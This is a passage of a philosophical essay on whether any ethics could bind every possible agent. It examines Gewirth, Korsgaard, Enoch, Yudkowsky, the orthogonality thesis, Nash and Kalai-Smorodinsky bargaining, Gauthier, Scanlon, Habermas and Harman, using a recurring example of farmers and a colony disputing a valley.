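6. Every other agent with purposes must therefore have the same right.

Gewirth called the result the Principle of Generic Consistency, which requires each agent to respect the freedom and well-being of those its actions affect, as well as its own. Where rights conflict, he ranked goods by how necessary they are for action. If the farmers would starve without a harvest and the colony wanted dry ground only for comfort, the farmers' claim would take priority without anyone adding up gains and losses.

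The fifth step stops an agent from claiming the right on some narrower ground. Suppose a farmer claims he has the right because he is clever. He would then have to say he would lose it if he became stupid. But he would still need freedom and well-being to act, so he would still have to claim the right.

The main dispute is over the fourth step. Gewirth argued that if I deny that others ought to leave my freedom alone, I accept that they may take it, which contradicts my judgement that I must have it. But this "must" is about what my purposes require, while "may" is about what other agents are permitted to do. A chess player who must keep her queen to win can still accept that her opponent may capture it. Bernard Williams pointed out that someone could also make no rules for other agents at all, and so neither claim a right nor give others permission.

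Gewirth's defenders reply that the right is only prudential at first, meaning that others ought not to interfere with me from the standpoint of my own interests. This makes the fourth step easier to accept but weakens the sixth. The farmers now have to accept only that, from the standpoint of the colony's interests, they ought not to flood the valley. They can agree and flood it anyway, because those interests aren't theirs. Deryck Beyleveld's 1991 book defending Gewirth answered dozens of objections, but this difficulty seems to remain.

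Even a successful version of the argument would show only that every agent must accept the principle to avoid contradicting itself. The principle might still be false, so the argument supports the authority of ethics more directly than its truth.

### Korsgaard on valuing one's own humanity

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Christine Korsgaard begins with the human ability to step back from an impulse. A villager who finds a purse wants to keep it, and she can ask whether wanting to gives her a reason to. To answer, she needs what Korsgaard calls a practical identity, a description of herself under which she values her life and actions, such as being a good neighbour. She could stop caring about being a neighbour, a mother or a citizen, but if she gave up every such identity, she would have no reason to do one thing rather than another.

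Korsgaard then asks why the villager needs any practical identity. She answers that the villager is a reflective being who cannot act without reasons, which is what Korsgaard means by "humanity". When the villager treats any of her identities as a source of reasons, she therefore treats her own humanity as valuable. So if she values anything, she must value her humanity.

Korsgaard's later book *Self-Constitution* (2009) relies more on what it is to act. *The End of Agency and the Origin of Morality* (2025), an Edinburgh master's dissertation, explains her comparison between acting and building a house. A house is for shelter, so one with holes in the roof is a bad house, and someone who ignores the standard entirely ends up with a heap of materials. Action also has standards. A movement is an agent's action only if the agent as a whole produces it, rather than some force working inside the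 agent. Korsgaard thinks only a self governed by Kant's law has the necessary unity, so an immoral act is a defective action and makes the person less of an agent. Nobody can avoid the standard by refusing to act, since even standing still would be a choice.

Both versions need a step from valuing my own humanity to valuing yours. I might value my humanity only because it is mine, as I might value my own survival. Korsgaard's reply in the earlier book draws on Wittgenstein's argument that no language can be essentially private. She holds that reasons are public too, so I can't understand another person's reasons without treating them as having some claim on me. This seems too strong. The farmers could understand the colony's reasons for wanting dry ground well enough to predict everything it would do, yet have no reason of their own to keep the valley dry.

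G. A. Cohen raised a related worry with the example of a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. On Korsgaard's account, his practical identity seems to oblige him to commit crimes. Korsgaard accepted that he has a real obligation, but thought he would give up the identity if he reflected fully, because it conflicts with valuing humanity. That would happen only if he had to value his victims' humanity as well as his own.

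A second problem is why anyone must value agency for its own sake. *The End of Agency and the Origin of Morality* argues that we value the ability to choose because of what we can do with it, so it can't be the source of everything else's value. Korsgaard argues that a procedure can have authority apart from its results, just as an acquittal stands even if people later learn that the defendant was guilty. The dissertation replies that if the jury had convicted an innocent man, we should find a way to release him. That reply is persuasive about trials, and it suggests that a procedure for unifying the self might also need support from some independent value.

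Sharon Street agrees with Korsgaard that normative truths depend on the practical point of view, but she objects to the question that Korsgaard uses to argue for the value of humanity. Someone who asks whether there is reason to take anything at all as a reason has set aside every value that could provide an answer. If the question makes no sense, Korsgaard cannot use the need to answer it to show that humanity is valuable.

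### Smith's ideal agents

Smith tries to get from concern for oneself to concern for others by asking what an ideal agent would be like. Such an agent would be as good as possible at knowing the world, whatever the world is like, and at satisfying its desires, whatever they are. These two abilities can conflict. If an agent wants to believe that grass is red, and grass is green, it can't both satisfy this desire and know the colour of grass. Smith concludes that an ideal agent must have a stronger desire not to interfere with its own ability to know things.

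Similar conflicts arise over time, because an agent's present desires could lead it to frustrate its later ones. Smith therefore gives the ideal agent further desires to leave its future self free and to maintain its abilities. He notes that other agents can also interfere with it or refuse to help, so its abilities would be more secure if the agents around it were ideal too, and if each wanted to help all the others and not interfere with them. Smith infers that every ideal agent must desire to help others and not interfere with them.

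But my desire to help you protects you rather than me. Smith compares my dependence on other people to my later self's dependence on my present self. The comparison shows why I would like other people to be helpful, but it doesn't show that I am a worse agent if I am not. A rough sea doesn't make someone a worse swimmer, and it is unclear why an agent's excellence should include the good will of its neighbours. Smith could answer that the colony might easily have been weaker than the farmers and needed their help, but a colony that is in fact stronger may not care about that possibility.

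### Agents and shmagents

In *Agency, Shmagency* (2006), David Enoch objected to any attempt to derive normative standards from the nature of action. On such theories, nobody counts as an agent without a particular aim, such as self-constitution. Enoch imagines a sceptic who is happy to be a "shmagent", which is just like an agent except that it lacks this aim. The sceptic can accept this account of agency and still ask why it matters whether anyone is an agent.

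The usual reply is that only an agent can ask this question. Asking for a reason is already deliberating about what to do, so the sceptic relies on the standards of agency while questioning their authority. Chess is different because someone can ask whether to play without already playing.

Matthew Silverstein, who defends theories of Korsgaard's general kind, thinks that people can escape agency. The dissertation *The End of Agency and the Origin of Morality* reports his point that someone can use his agency to end it, by deliberately doing something that will stop him from being an agent. He must act to do this, but that doesn't make his escape impossible. The dissertation gives the example of a suicidal person who sees no point in going on choosing. Telling this person that he is choosing even now would be a poor answer.

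Enoch also argued in a later paper that being unable to escape agency doesn't by itself give us a reason to meet its standards. If I were stuck in a chess game I could never leave, I might still have no reason to try to win. This seems right, although a defender of Korsgaard can reply that the trapped player can judge the game by reasons from outside it, while there are no such reasons outside agency. This reply works best against a sceptic who asks for reasons, and has no force against a shmagent that never asks for them.

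A universal ethics might have to cover real shmagents. The colony is an agent in the broad sense used so far, but it may have no interest in being a unified self that gives laws to itself. If agency requires such an interest, the colony isn't an agent in Korsgaard's sense and her argument doesn't apply to it. The argument does apply if agency requires only choosing on the basis of wants, but that leaves much less from which to derive morality.

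### A coherent Caligula

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, recalls that Allan Gibbard answered Korsgaard with a thoroughly coherent version of Caligula, the Roman emperor notorious for cruelty. This Caligula wants as much suffering in the world as possible, has made no factual or logical mistake, and has no other values that conflict with this aim. Street later made such a figure a standard test for theories of reasons.

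Caligula can accept the first three steps of Gewirth's argument. He needs his freedom and health to torture people, so he protects them. He rejects the fourth step because he claims no right against anyone who tries to stop him. He can resist Korsgaard's argument almost as easily. He values his ability to choose because it helps him cause pain, and he would give it up by dying if that caused more pain. He can agree that his victims value their humanity, since knowing this may help him torment them. Smith would say that Caligula lacks the desires of an ideal agent, but Caligula can excel at learning about the world and getting what he wants without wanting others to have the same success.

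A Kantian could object that describing Caligula as coherent doesn't prove that he is. People once thought they could trisect any angle with a straightedge and compass, which turned out to be impossible, and Caligula's values may likewise contain a contradiction we haven't noticed. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats the case as a proof. But mathematicians had to prove that trisection was impossible, and the Kantian needs a similar proof that Caligula's values are contradictory. Each of the three arguments relies on a step that Caligula seems able to reject without contradicting himself.

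Street accepts that, on her view, this Caligula has most reason to torture people, because an agent's reasons depend on the values it starts with. She makes this conclusion less shocking by pointing out how unlike any actual human he would be, and the rest of us would still have excellent reasons to stop him. *The End of Agency and the Origin of Morality* argues that everyone naturally shares one fundamental vision of goodness, which would avoid such variation. Human disagreement makes that hard to believe, and even if the claim were true of humans, it wouldn't cover the colony.

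### Minds that no argument would persuade

In *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, makes the more general claim that no argument, moral or otherwise, would persuade every possible mind. He argues first from the number of possible minds. Roughly 2 to the power of a trillion minds could be specified in a trillion bits or fewer, so a claim about all of them has about that many chances to be false.

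This heuristic is weak, because the conditions for belonging to a large class can make a claim true of every member. For example, each of those minds has a specification no longer than a trillion bits, and counting more of them doesn't make that claim any more likely to be false. Similarly, if being rational somehow required an agent to reject torture, even a vast number of rational minds would include no exception. The number of possible minds suggests an exception only if we already have reason to think that rationality has no such requirement.

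Yudkowsky's second argument, which doesn't depend on counting, is that for any argument we can specify a mind that hears all of it and does not agree. A mind is a physical system, so its agreement with an argument is a physical event. He imagines a mind that accepts an argument at the moment one of its transistors puts out +3 volts. We could then design a nearly identical mind in which a little grey man climbs out of a trapdoor at that moment and sets the transistor to −3 volts.

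The example of the little grey man does seem to refute the claim that some argument would persuade every possible mind. Gewirth and Kant made a different claim, that anyone who rejects morality is irrational. Gewirth could say that the grey man makes the mind contradict itself, and it is easy to specify minds that do that. Caligula is a harder case for Gewirth, because Caligula's reasoning has no obvious fault.

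### The same problem in mathematics and science

Arguments in math and science also fail to persuade every possible mind. *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science*, a later essay, points out that some possible minds reject modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer "B" from "A" and "if A then B". Such a mind could accept every premise of an argument and never draw the conclusion, like Lewis Carroll's tortoise.

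Other minds would never learn from experience. In an example the essay takes from Yudkowsky, an urn holds ten balls, and a mind is certain that each ball had a one-in-four chance of being red, independently of the rest. After drawing three red balls, it still gives the next ball a one-in-four chance of being red. Its calculation is correct, because on its assumptions the first three balls carry no information about the fourth. Some minds could even expect the future to be unlike the past, and treat the past failures of this expectation as a reason to keep it.

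None of this is a reason to doubt logic or to think the urn has no definite contents. The essay adds that some possible minds would believe in a young earth whatever evidence they saw, yet the earth still has a definite age. So an argument's failure to persuade every mind doesn't show that its conclusion is false or that the subject has no truths.

A comment under the essay distinguishes persuading any mind from persuading any sufficiently sane one. All sane minds might eventually accept relativity, but a sane mind that wanted only paperclips might never come to value life or justice. Another commenter suspects that "sane" here just means "persuaded by what persuades us". One answer is to call a mind sane if it tends to draw true conclusions from a wide variety of evidence. The mind with the urn fails this test if most of the balls are red, because its predictions keep going wrong. Caligula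 can pass it, because his predictions about the world can be as good as anyone's.

Caligula might know exactly what is moral and not care, so a universalist can't assume that he also fails the test because he has false beliefs about morality. The comparison with science therefore shows that moral truths could exist even if some agents never respond to them, but it provides no evidence that they do exist. It also identifies nothing in ethics like the failed predictions that count against the mind with the urn.

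The little grey man and Caligula count against convergence, but they don't affect whether the standard is true. If convergence means that every possible mind would come to live by the standard, the little grey man is a counterexample. If it covers only agents that reflect without mistakes, he may be excluded as mistaken, but Caligula is still a counterexample if he really is coherent. Whether the standard has authority over Caligula still depends on whether Hume or Kant was right about reasons.

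### Goals that are useful to almost any agent

In 2008 a blogger who wrote as Roko suggested that we adopt as ends the things that almost every agent would find useful as means. Almost any agent, whether it wants paperclips or paintings, does better with more energy and knowledge. Roko called such things "universal instrumental values" and thought they included creativity. A morality built on them seemed to him more objective than one built on human tastes.

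Yudkowsky replied that this confuses a means with the reason for having it. Being able to travel is useful to almost everyone, so on Roko's proposal we should value driving for its own sake, even with nowhere to go. But travel is useful only because people have places they want to reach. Eliminating rivals can also be useful for many purposes, and few people would want that in their morality.

The proposal also assumes that it matters how many agents share a goal. That number may be a matter of fact once someone has decided how to classify goals and how much weight to give each kind of possible agent. But an agent that cares only about paperclips would have no reason to change its goals after learning what most other agents pursue. Roko later accepted most of this criticism.

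Agents can also want "the same thing" and be in complete conflict. Kant joked about a king who said that he wanted just what his brother Charles wanted, which was Milan. Suppose a dam controls the valley's water, and the farmers control the dam for a share *f* of the year and the colony controls it for the remaining 1 − *f*. Both want control of the dam, but the farmers always prefer a higher *f* and the colony a lower one, so their rankings are exact opposites. The farmers want the dam for themselves, and the colony has no wish to bring that about.

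Two parties share an end only if they want the same outcome, such as a dam that never bursts. Even then, each may want it only as a means to something else. Armstrong notes in *General Purpose Intelligence* that skill at cooperating is useful to agents with very different goals, and that an agent that cooperates only for its usefulness would stop when cooperation no longer served its purpose. He compares goals that are useful in this way to Rawls's primary goods.

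### Whether intelligence leads to morality

Armstrong defends a version of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any final goal. On this view, high intelligence need not lead an agent to morality. Armstrong excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be less effective, and goals too complicated for the agent to use. He argues that anyone who denies the thesis for some goal must hold that a society could not build an effective agent with that goal, even with a million years, huge resources and a strong desire to succeed. He also points to the moral variety among brilliant scientists, from the humane Charles Darwin to Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare programme.

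Armstrong uses "intelligence" to mean effectiveness at achieving goals in many situations, so his argument doesn't refute Kant, whose claim was about reason. But Armstrong's argument makes it hard to believe that an agent would become moral just by getting better at achieving its goals.

Petersen thinks that complicated goals may make a difference. Suppose a machine is told to produce as many paperclips as possible. Its makers can't settle in advance every question about what counts as a paperclip, such as whether to include staples or clips too small to hold any paper, so the machine has to learn what its goal is. Petersen proposes that it can do this by aiming for coherence among its beliefs and possible goals, much as Ebenezer Scrooge can work out that he wants good company more than money without having had a precise definition of happiness all along. This is meant to answer the objection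 that a machine can't learn its final goal, because any standard it used to correct that goal would seem to be its real final goal.

Petersen then argues that coherence has to extend over time. He uses Street's example of Hortense, who cares about future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. She books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save on anaesthetic. She knows that when the day comes she will be horrified and try to cancel, so she has to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. She seems more like two people in conflict than one person with a strange preference, so Petersen thinks a coherent agent must cooperate with its later selves.

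Software that can copy itself may have no sharp line between its later selves and its descendants. Petersen holds that such an agent would see itself as part of a continuing thread of goals that runs back through its designers to other people. It would therefore try to make its goals cohere with everyone's, which he thinks is close to ethical reasoning. He gives this argument only about a 30 per cent chance of holding for superintelligent machines, and accepts that it may fail for a machine with a simple, exactly specified goal.

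The least convincing step is the one from understanding earlier agents' goals to sharing them. A man may know why his grandfather started a feud and still decide to end it. Blurring the boundaries between an agent and its copies doesn't help the argument much, since copies of Caligula would all want more suffering. He could consider everyone's goals in order to work out how to hurt them, and his plans would be perfectly coherent.

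Richard Carrier argues that moral facts exist wherever there are rational agents. On his view, an agent morally ought to do whatever it would most want to do if it reasoned without fallacy from true beliefs, and there is presumably a fact about what that is for every rational agent. He adds that if God had objective reasons to value something, those would be reasons for everyone else too, so ethics doesn't need God to supply them.

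Carrier expects humans to agree on a good deal because they share so much of their psychology. But the argument shows at most that every agent has some standard, not that all agents share one. Even after reasoning perfectly, the farmers might most want the valley flooded and the colony might most want it dry. Carrier's account would then give a true answer about what each ought to do, and the answers would conflict.

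## Agreement between agents in place of a common measure

Even if the farmers ought to flood the valley and the colony ought to keep it dry, both may do better by making a deal than by fighting. Each side only has to compare its own prospects with and without the deal, just as two people can swap an apple for a pear without knowing which of them enjoys fruit more. Some philosophers hope to build a moral standard from terms that agents could accept in this way, so that nobody would have to measure one agent's gains against another's.

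### Nash's solution

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) derived the product formula that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt later adapted for moral theories. He considers two rational agents who know each other's preferences and can cooperate in more than one way. Each has a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function that equals 0 if they fail to agree. They may agree on any available option or on a lottery between options. He looks for a rule that selects one agreement in every such situation.

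The rule has to meet four conditions. *Efficiency* rules out an agreement if another available one is better for both agents. *Symmetry* requires equal utilities when the agents' positions are interchangeable. *Scale invariance* means that changing the unit of either agent's utilities must not change the agreement. *Independence* means that the rule must still select the same agreement if some of the others become unavailable. (Economists often call this "independence of irrelevant alternatives", but it differs from Arrow's condition of that name.) Nash proved that only one rule meets all four. It multiplies the two agents' gains relative to having no agreement and selects the agreement with the largest product.

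In the earlier example, A values X, Y and Z at 10, 0 and 6, and B values them at 0, 4 and 2. If failing to agree is worth 0 to both, the products of their values are 0 for X, 0 for Y and 12 for Z, and no lottery over the three has a higher product than Z. Multiplying B's numbers by 5 raises Z's product to 60, which is still the highest, whereas the same change moved the highest total from X to Y.

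The proof uses the freedom to choose units. Dividing A's utilities by 6 and B's by 2 makes Z worth 1 to each. No option or lottery now gives the agents a total above 2. If one did, some lottery between it and Z would have a larger product than Z. The proof then adds an imaginary option, W, worth 2 to A and nothing to B. Since Y is worth 2 to B and nothing to A, the agents' positions are now interchangeable. By symmetry and efficiency, each must get 1, which is what Z gives them. Taking W away leaves Z available, so by independence Z is still the solution.

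Nash's rule works without a common unit because it compares proportions. In his example, Bill and Jack barter their belongings. Under one trade, Bill gains 14 and Jack gains 4. If Bill also hands over a ball worth 2 to him and 1 to Jack, their gains become 12 and 5. The total falls from 18 to 17, but the product rises from 56 to 60, so Jack gets the ball. Jack's gain grows by a quarter, while Bill's shrinks by only a seventh.

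Other rules also avoid a common unit. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four axioms leads to a solution that gives each agent the same share of the most it could gain. A could gain at most 10 and B at most 4, so this solution is a lottery with a 10 in 11 chance of Z and a 1 in 11 chance of Y. Each agent then gets about 55 per cent of its maximum.

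Now suppose W is a real option, worth 12 to A in the original units and nothing to B. Adding W doesn't change the solution under Nash's rule. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, A's maximum rises to 12 and the solution becomes Z, so A benefits from an option that nobody chooses. One could call this unfair to B, or argue that A deserves more because it is giving up more. The agents' preferences don't determine which view is right, so choosing the axioms already seems to involve some judgement about fairness.

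### Where bargaining starts

Suppose B could secure 2.5 without any agreement, perhaps by building a dam upstream, while A would still get 0. B would then refuse Z, which is worth only 2 to it. A lottery with a chance *p* of Y, and Z otherwise, gives A a gain of 6(1 − *p*) and B a gain of 2*p* − 0.5. The product of these gains is largest when *p* is 0.625, so the agreement is a 62.5 per cent chance of Y and a 37.5 per cent chance of Z, worth 2.25 to A and 3.25 to B. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution gives the same lottery here.

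A now gets less than half of what it got under the first agreement, although neither agent's preferences have changed. The judge no longer has to decide how A's units convert into B's, but now has to decide whether B's dam should count.

In the situations Nash considered, neither agent could affect the other without its consent, so the result of disagreement was clear. But the farmers and the colony can harm each other. Suppose B can get nothing alone but can wreck A's fields without losing anything itself, which would leave A at −6. If both agents treat this as the result of disagreement, Nash's formula selects an even chance of Y or Z, worth 3 to each. The threat increases B's gain by half, even though B never carries it out. Rawls described the principle behind such results as "to each according to his threat advantage", which few people would consider a moral principle.

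### Gauthier's attempt to make the start fair

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) tries to exclude threats without assuming any morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* explains that Gauthier wanted to show that self-interested agents have reason to accept moral constraints because cooperation makes them all better off. The parties know who they are and what they own, but they must start from what each has obtained without bettering itself by making others worse off, a condition Gauthier adapted from John Locke. B could therefore keep the 2.5 if it earned this without harming anyone, but its threat against A's fields would not count.

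From this starting point, Gauthier measures each party's concession as a share of the most it could have gained, and selects the agreement that makes the largest concession as small as possible. If A and B each get 0 without an agreement, this selects Kalai and Smorodinsky's lottery, in which each concedes about 45 per cent. In 2013 Gauthier stopped describing the parties as bargainers who each maximise their own utility. Instead, they look for an outcome that wastes no possible benefit and makes the smallest proportionate gain as large as possible, which for A and B is the same lottery.

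Gauthier excludes force on prudential grounds. An agent coerced into an agreement has little reason to keep it, so the agreement won't last. But a weak agent may keep an unfair agreement for years because breaking it would bring back the threat. It is also unclear which baseline to use when judging whether the colony has made the farmers worse off. If the colony diverts half the stream, the farmers have less water than last year, but they may have more than if the colony had never arrived and cleared the channel. Someone has to choose the baseline, and choosing it on grounds of fairness would assume the morality that the agreement was supposed to produce.

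Even without force, unequal talents can give some parties much better fallback positions than others. Critics also question whether rational agents must accept the symmetry between parties that these bargaining theories assume. John Thrasher argued in 2014 that symmetry is a substantive constraint that Gauthier's approach can't justify, and Johanna Thoma defended such assumptions in 2015.

Gauthier also assumed that the parties take no interest in one another's interests. Susan Dimock points out that without this assumption, people with strong sympathies may accept bad terms, and that many cultures bring women up to put other people first. But Donald Hubin argued that real people who care about others may not comply with a bargain based on preferences they don't have.

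Compliance is a problem for selfish parties too, because each may do best by cheating while the others keep the agreement. Gauthier answered that rational agents would train themselves to keep agreements with others who have done the same. Many commentators doubt this, partly because an agent could do better still by only appearing trustworthy. Jean Hampton raised a similar difficulty for Thomas Hobbes's account of the social contract. If passion or calculation prevents people from cooperating before the contract, the same cause should lead them to break it afterwards.

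### Principles nobody could reasonably reject

T. M. Scanlon starts from a different motive, the wish to justify one's conduct to others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, his *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) holds that an act is wrong if it would be disallowed by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Scanlon's parties know their own circumstances, as Gauthier's do, but they don't try to get the best deal. B could not reject a principle merely because its dam would let it do better.

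Scanlon compares individuals' objections one at a time. If a principle burdens me but every alternative would place a greater burden on someone else, I cannot reasonably reject it. Many small objections don't add up to a large one. In one of his cases, we must choose between letting an innocent person suffer electric shocks and interrupting a televised sporting event that millions of people are enjoying. No viewer's burden would be nearly as great as that person's, so we should interrupt the broadcast.

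This procedure needs no totals, but it still needs comparisons between agents. To apply it to the valley, we have to know whether a hungry farmer's objection to drought is stronger than a colony member's objection to wet ground. Scanlon also allows objections that don't concern well-being, such as the objection that a principle fails to respect people because it distributes benefits by race. This makes the theory more plausible, but it also requires us to compare the strength of objections that differ even more in kind.

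Refusing to add objections together also causes problems. Suppose a lifeguard can save either five swimmers on one rock or one swimmer on another. Each of the six has the same objection to drowning, so it might seem that the lifeguard should toss a coin. Some of Scanlon's defenders reply that a coin toss would treat the case as if only one person were on the first rock, and that the other four could reasonably object to being ignored. That reply doesn't work when the burdens are slightly unequal. Derek Parfit discussed a choice between one person suffering agony for a hundred years and a million people suffering it for a hundred years minus a day. If the largest individual objection must always be decisive, we must spare the one person and let the million suffer.

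Critics also say that the theory is redundant. If I can reject a principle because it permits something wrong, we must know what is wrong before we use the test. Defenders usually answer that "it is wrong" is not an admissible objection. People may appeal only to what a principle does to them, and comparing those objections determines what is wrong. This avoids the circularity, but the result still depends heavily on what counts as "reasonable".

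Jeb, a hypothetical Amish farmer, wants no part of modern life but lives under a flight path. Falling debris might kill him, and he sees no benefit in flying for anyone. Can he reasonably reject every principle that permits flying? One answer is that Jeb, like everyone else, benefits from a society in which people may follow their own values, even if this exposes others to small risks. That answer is sensible for someone who values such freedom, but if Jeb doesn't, calling his rejection unreasonable means judging his values by a standard he hasn't accepted. Scanlon's theory doesn't claim to show from outside morality what is reasonable, so it has little to offer an agent like Caligula who has no wish to justify himself.

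### Agreement in ideal discussion

Jürgen Habermas holds that agents must talk to one another to find out what they can all accept. Unlike Kant's test, which one person can apply alone, his requires a discussion among everyone affected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* lists his rules for this discussion: anyone able to speak and act may take part, question any claim, introduce any claim and express their needs, and nobody may use coercion to prevent this. For Habermas, a norm is valid only if everyone could freely accept how each person's interests would be affected if it were generally followed.

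Habermas thought that people who argue already rely on the rules of discussion. Someone who asserts "It is raining but I don't believe it" undermines her own assertion, even though both parts of it could be true. Similarly, a speaker who claims to convince others by reasons, but forbids them to ask questions, seems to undermine that claim. This is a fairly good argument about the rules of discussion, but those rules don't cover how people act afterwards, so the farmers could answer every question the colony asks and then flood the valley.

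Habermas first tried to derive his moral principle, a test for valid norms, from the rules of discussion and a weak idea of what justifying a norm means. Almost none of his followers or critics think the derivation works, and he gradually added stronger premises. Seyla Benhabib proposed relying openly on the moral premises of "universal respect" and "egalitarian reciprocity". That seems more honest, but an agent that rejects those premises can reject the conclusion.

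An ideal discussion may also end without agreement. If every norm needs everyone's consent, each party has a veto, as in Gibbard's oligarchy. The farmers and the colony might understand each other perfectly and still want different things. Idealising them further until they agreed would make the result depend on which of their interests the idealisation removed.

### Agents outside the agreement

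Nash considered only cases in which both agents could gain. If B could secure 4 alone, no agreement would make it better off, so it would have no reason to negotiate. A much stronger colony might be in this position. Agents also gain nothing by including others that can neither help nor threaten them.

Animals are the clearest case. A party to an agreement might protect some of them indirectly. Suppose Bob will make an agreement with Jane only if she accepts duties to his dog, Rosko. If she accepts, Rosko has a claim of his own against her, but only because Bob cares about him. A stray dog that nobody cares about has no such claim.

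People with severe disabilities may also have little to bargain with. Lawrence Becker suggested in 2005 that self-interested contractors would set up insurance to provide decent care for anyone who needed it. But people who know they are healthy have less reason to pay the same premiums as those who are already disabled. Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis replied that disabled people can contribute by building trust, which makes cooperation easier for everyone. This argument may extend the agreement to more people, but their protection would still depend on what they contribute.

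The lecture notes *Contractualism on animals* argue that Scanlon's approach excludes animals too, because agents with no prior moral beliefs about animals would not agree to rules that gave animals basic rights. Scanlon suggests two responses. One is that his theory covers only what people owe to one another, and that there are other moral reasons not to torture a cat. The other is to let trustees object on an animal's behalf. A trustee for a hen would have to know how bad the hen's life is and how its burden compares with a farmer's, so this response still faces the problem of comparing welfare across species.

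Future people can't bargain with us either, since we can affect them but they can't help or harm us. A theory of mutual advantage therefore seems to imply that we owe distant generations nothing. Scanlon can avoid this result, because people who will suffer from a leaking power plant could reasonably reject a principle that let us build it. His theory has more trouble when our choice determines who will exist. In a case from Parfit, Mary has a child in winter to avoid a mild inconvenience, knowing that a child born then will have serious ailments. If she had waited until summer, she would have had a different child. The winter child has a life worth living and would otherwise not have existed, and the summer child never exists to object. If Mary acts wrongly, it is hard to say whose objection makes it wrong.

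Some agents who could bargain may not want to. In Slate Star Codex's *Whose Utilitarianism?*, two groups with conflicting moral convictions act on the treaty they would sign if they could coordinate perfectly. One group stops burning churches and the other stops burning abortion clinics. The author expects the treaty to treat people equally even if one group has more guns, as long as enough people on both sides already believe in respecting others' preferences. The equality therefore comes from the parties' existing morals. He would not sign such a treaty with a future society whose members want only electrical stimulation of their pleasure centres, because he would rather rebuild that society than compromise with it.

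### Harman's relativism

Harman (1978), in *What Is Moral Relativism?*, accepts that some agents fall outside our moral demands. He argues that a demand applies to an agent only if the agent accepts it (that is, intends to comply with it) or would accept it if not for ignorance of non-moral facts, a failure to reason something through, or a mental defect such as confusion. He agrees with Kant that a moral demand must give anyone it applies to a compelling reason to comply but, unlike Kant, thinks that agents can reject even basic demands without making any mistake. On this view, if a professional criminal has no qualms about killing for gain, and neither ignorance nor irrationality explains this, the moral ban on killing doesn't apply to him, though the rest of us may still have every reason to stop him.

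In other work, Harman traced morality to implicit bargaining among people with different powers and resources. He thought this explained why many people regard the duty not to harm as stricter than the duty to help. Everyone benefits from a ban on harm, but the rich would give more than they received under a strong duty to help, so they would agree only to a weaker one. This is a somewhat plausible explanation of what people believe, but it doesn't show that the belief is right. Someone who thinks we owe the poor more could take it as evidence that bargaining power has distorted our morals.

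One objection to Harman is that his own account contains a universal principle, namely that every agent is bound by whatever it would rationally accept. Harman replies that this is a demand of rationality, not of morality. Even if the principle were moral, a universalist would gain little, because, like Carrier's, it could still bind different agents to different standards. Harman's view also has a drawback. If the colony in the valley rejects the relevant morality without making any mistake, the farmers would be misusing moral language by saying that the colony ought not to flood an occupied farmhouse.

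### How much agreement can do

Of the four tasks a common framework must perform, bargaining helps most with comparison. Nash's rule selects an agreement without an exchange rate between agents, though it relies on a starting point that the agents may dispute. It doesn't help with representation, since an agent with lexicographic values like the colony's has no numerical gain to multiply. Computing an agreement is easy with two agents and three options, but predicting what every affected agent could accept after an ideal discussion is much harder. *Whose Utilitarianism?* concedes that its imagined treaty suffers from "complete outlandish incomputability".

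Bargaining also partly answers the question of authority. An agent that gains from an agreement has a reason of its own to enter it, but may have no such reason to obey an impartial observer. An agent that can do better alone lacks this reason to enter the agreement, and one that does enter can lose its reason to keep it after receiving its share.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* describes theories on which a rule is justified by the fact that everyone would agree to it, rather than by any independently correct reasons for agreeing. If the agreement is of Gauthier's kind, the content of ethics depends on what agents want and what they could get alone. In the first example, Z is objectively the Nash solution for A and B, but the solution changes if B builds a dam, so it isn't a standard that holds whatever agents value. A universal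 principle might still require every agent to keep fair agreements. Justifying that principle by an agreement would be circular, because the agreement would bind the parties only if the principle were already true.

Scanlon's theory is closer to a universal objective ethics. His principles don't depend on bargaining power, and torture is wrong on his view even if its victims happen not to object. But the principles do depend on which objections are strongest. If one answer to that question is true for every agent, some objective facts about reasons exist before any agreement, and the agreement only organises them. If there is no such answer, the principles hold only among agents with a similar idea of what is reasonable. Habermas (1998) accepts that his own theory cannot present the validity of moral norms in realist terms. His norms can still be universal in the sense that everyone could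 accept them, but their validity then depends on agreement in discussion, which the colony may never reach.
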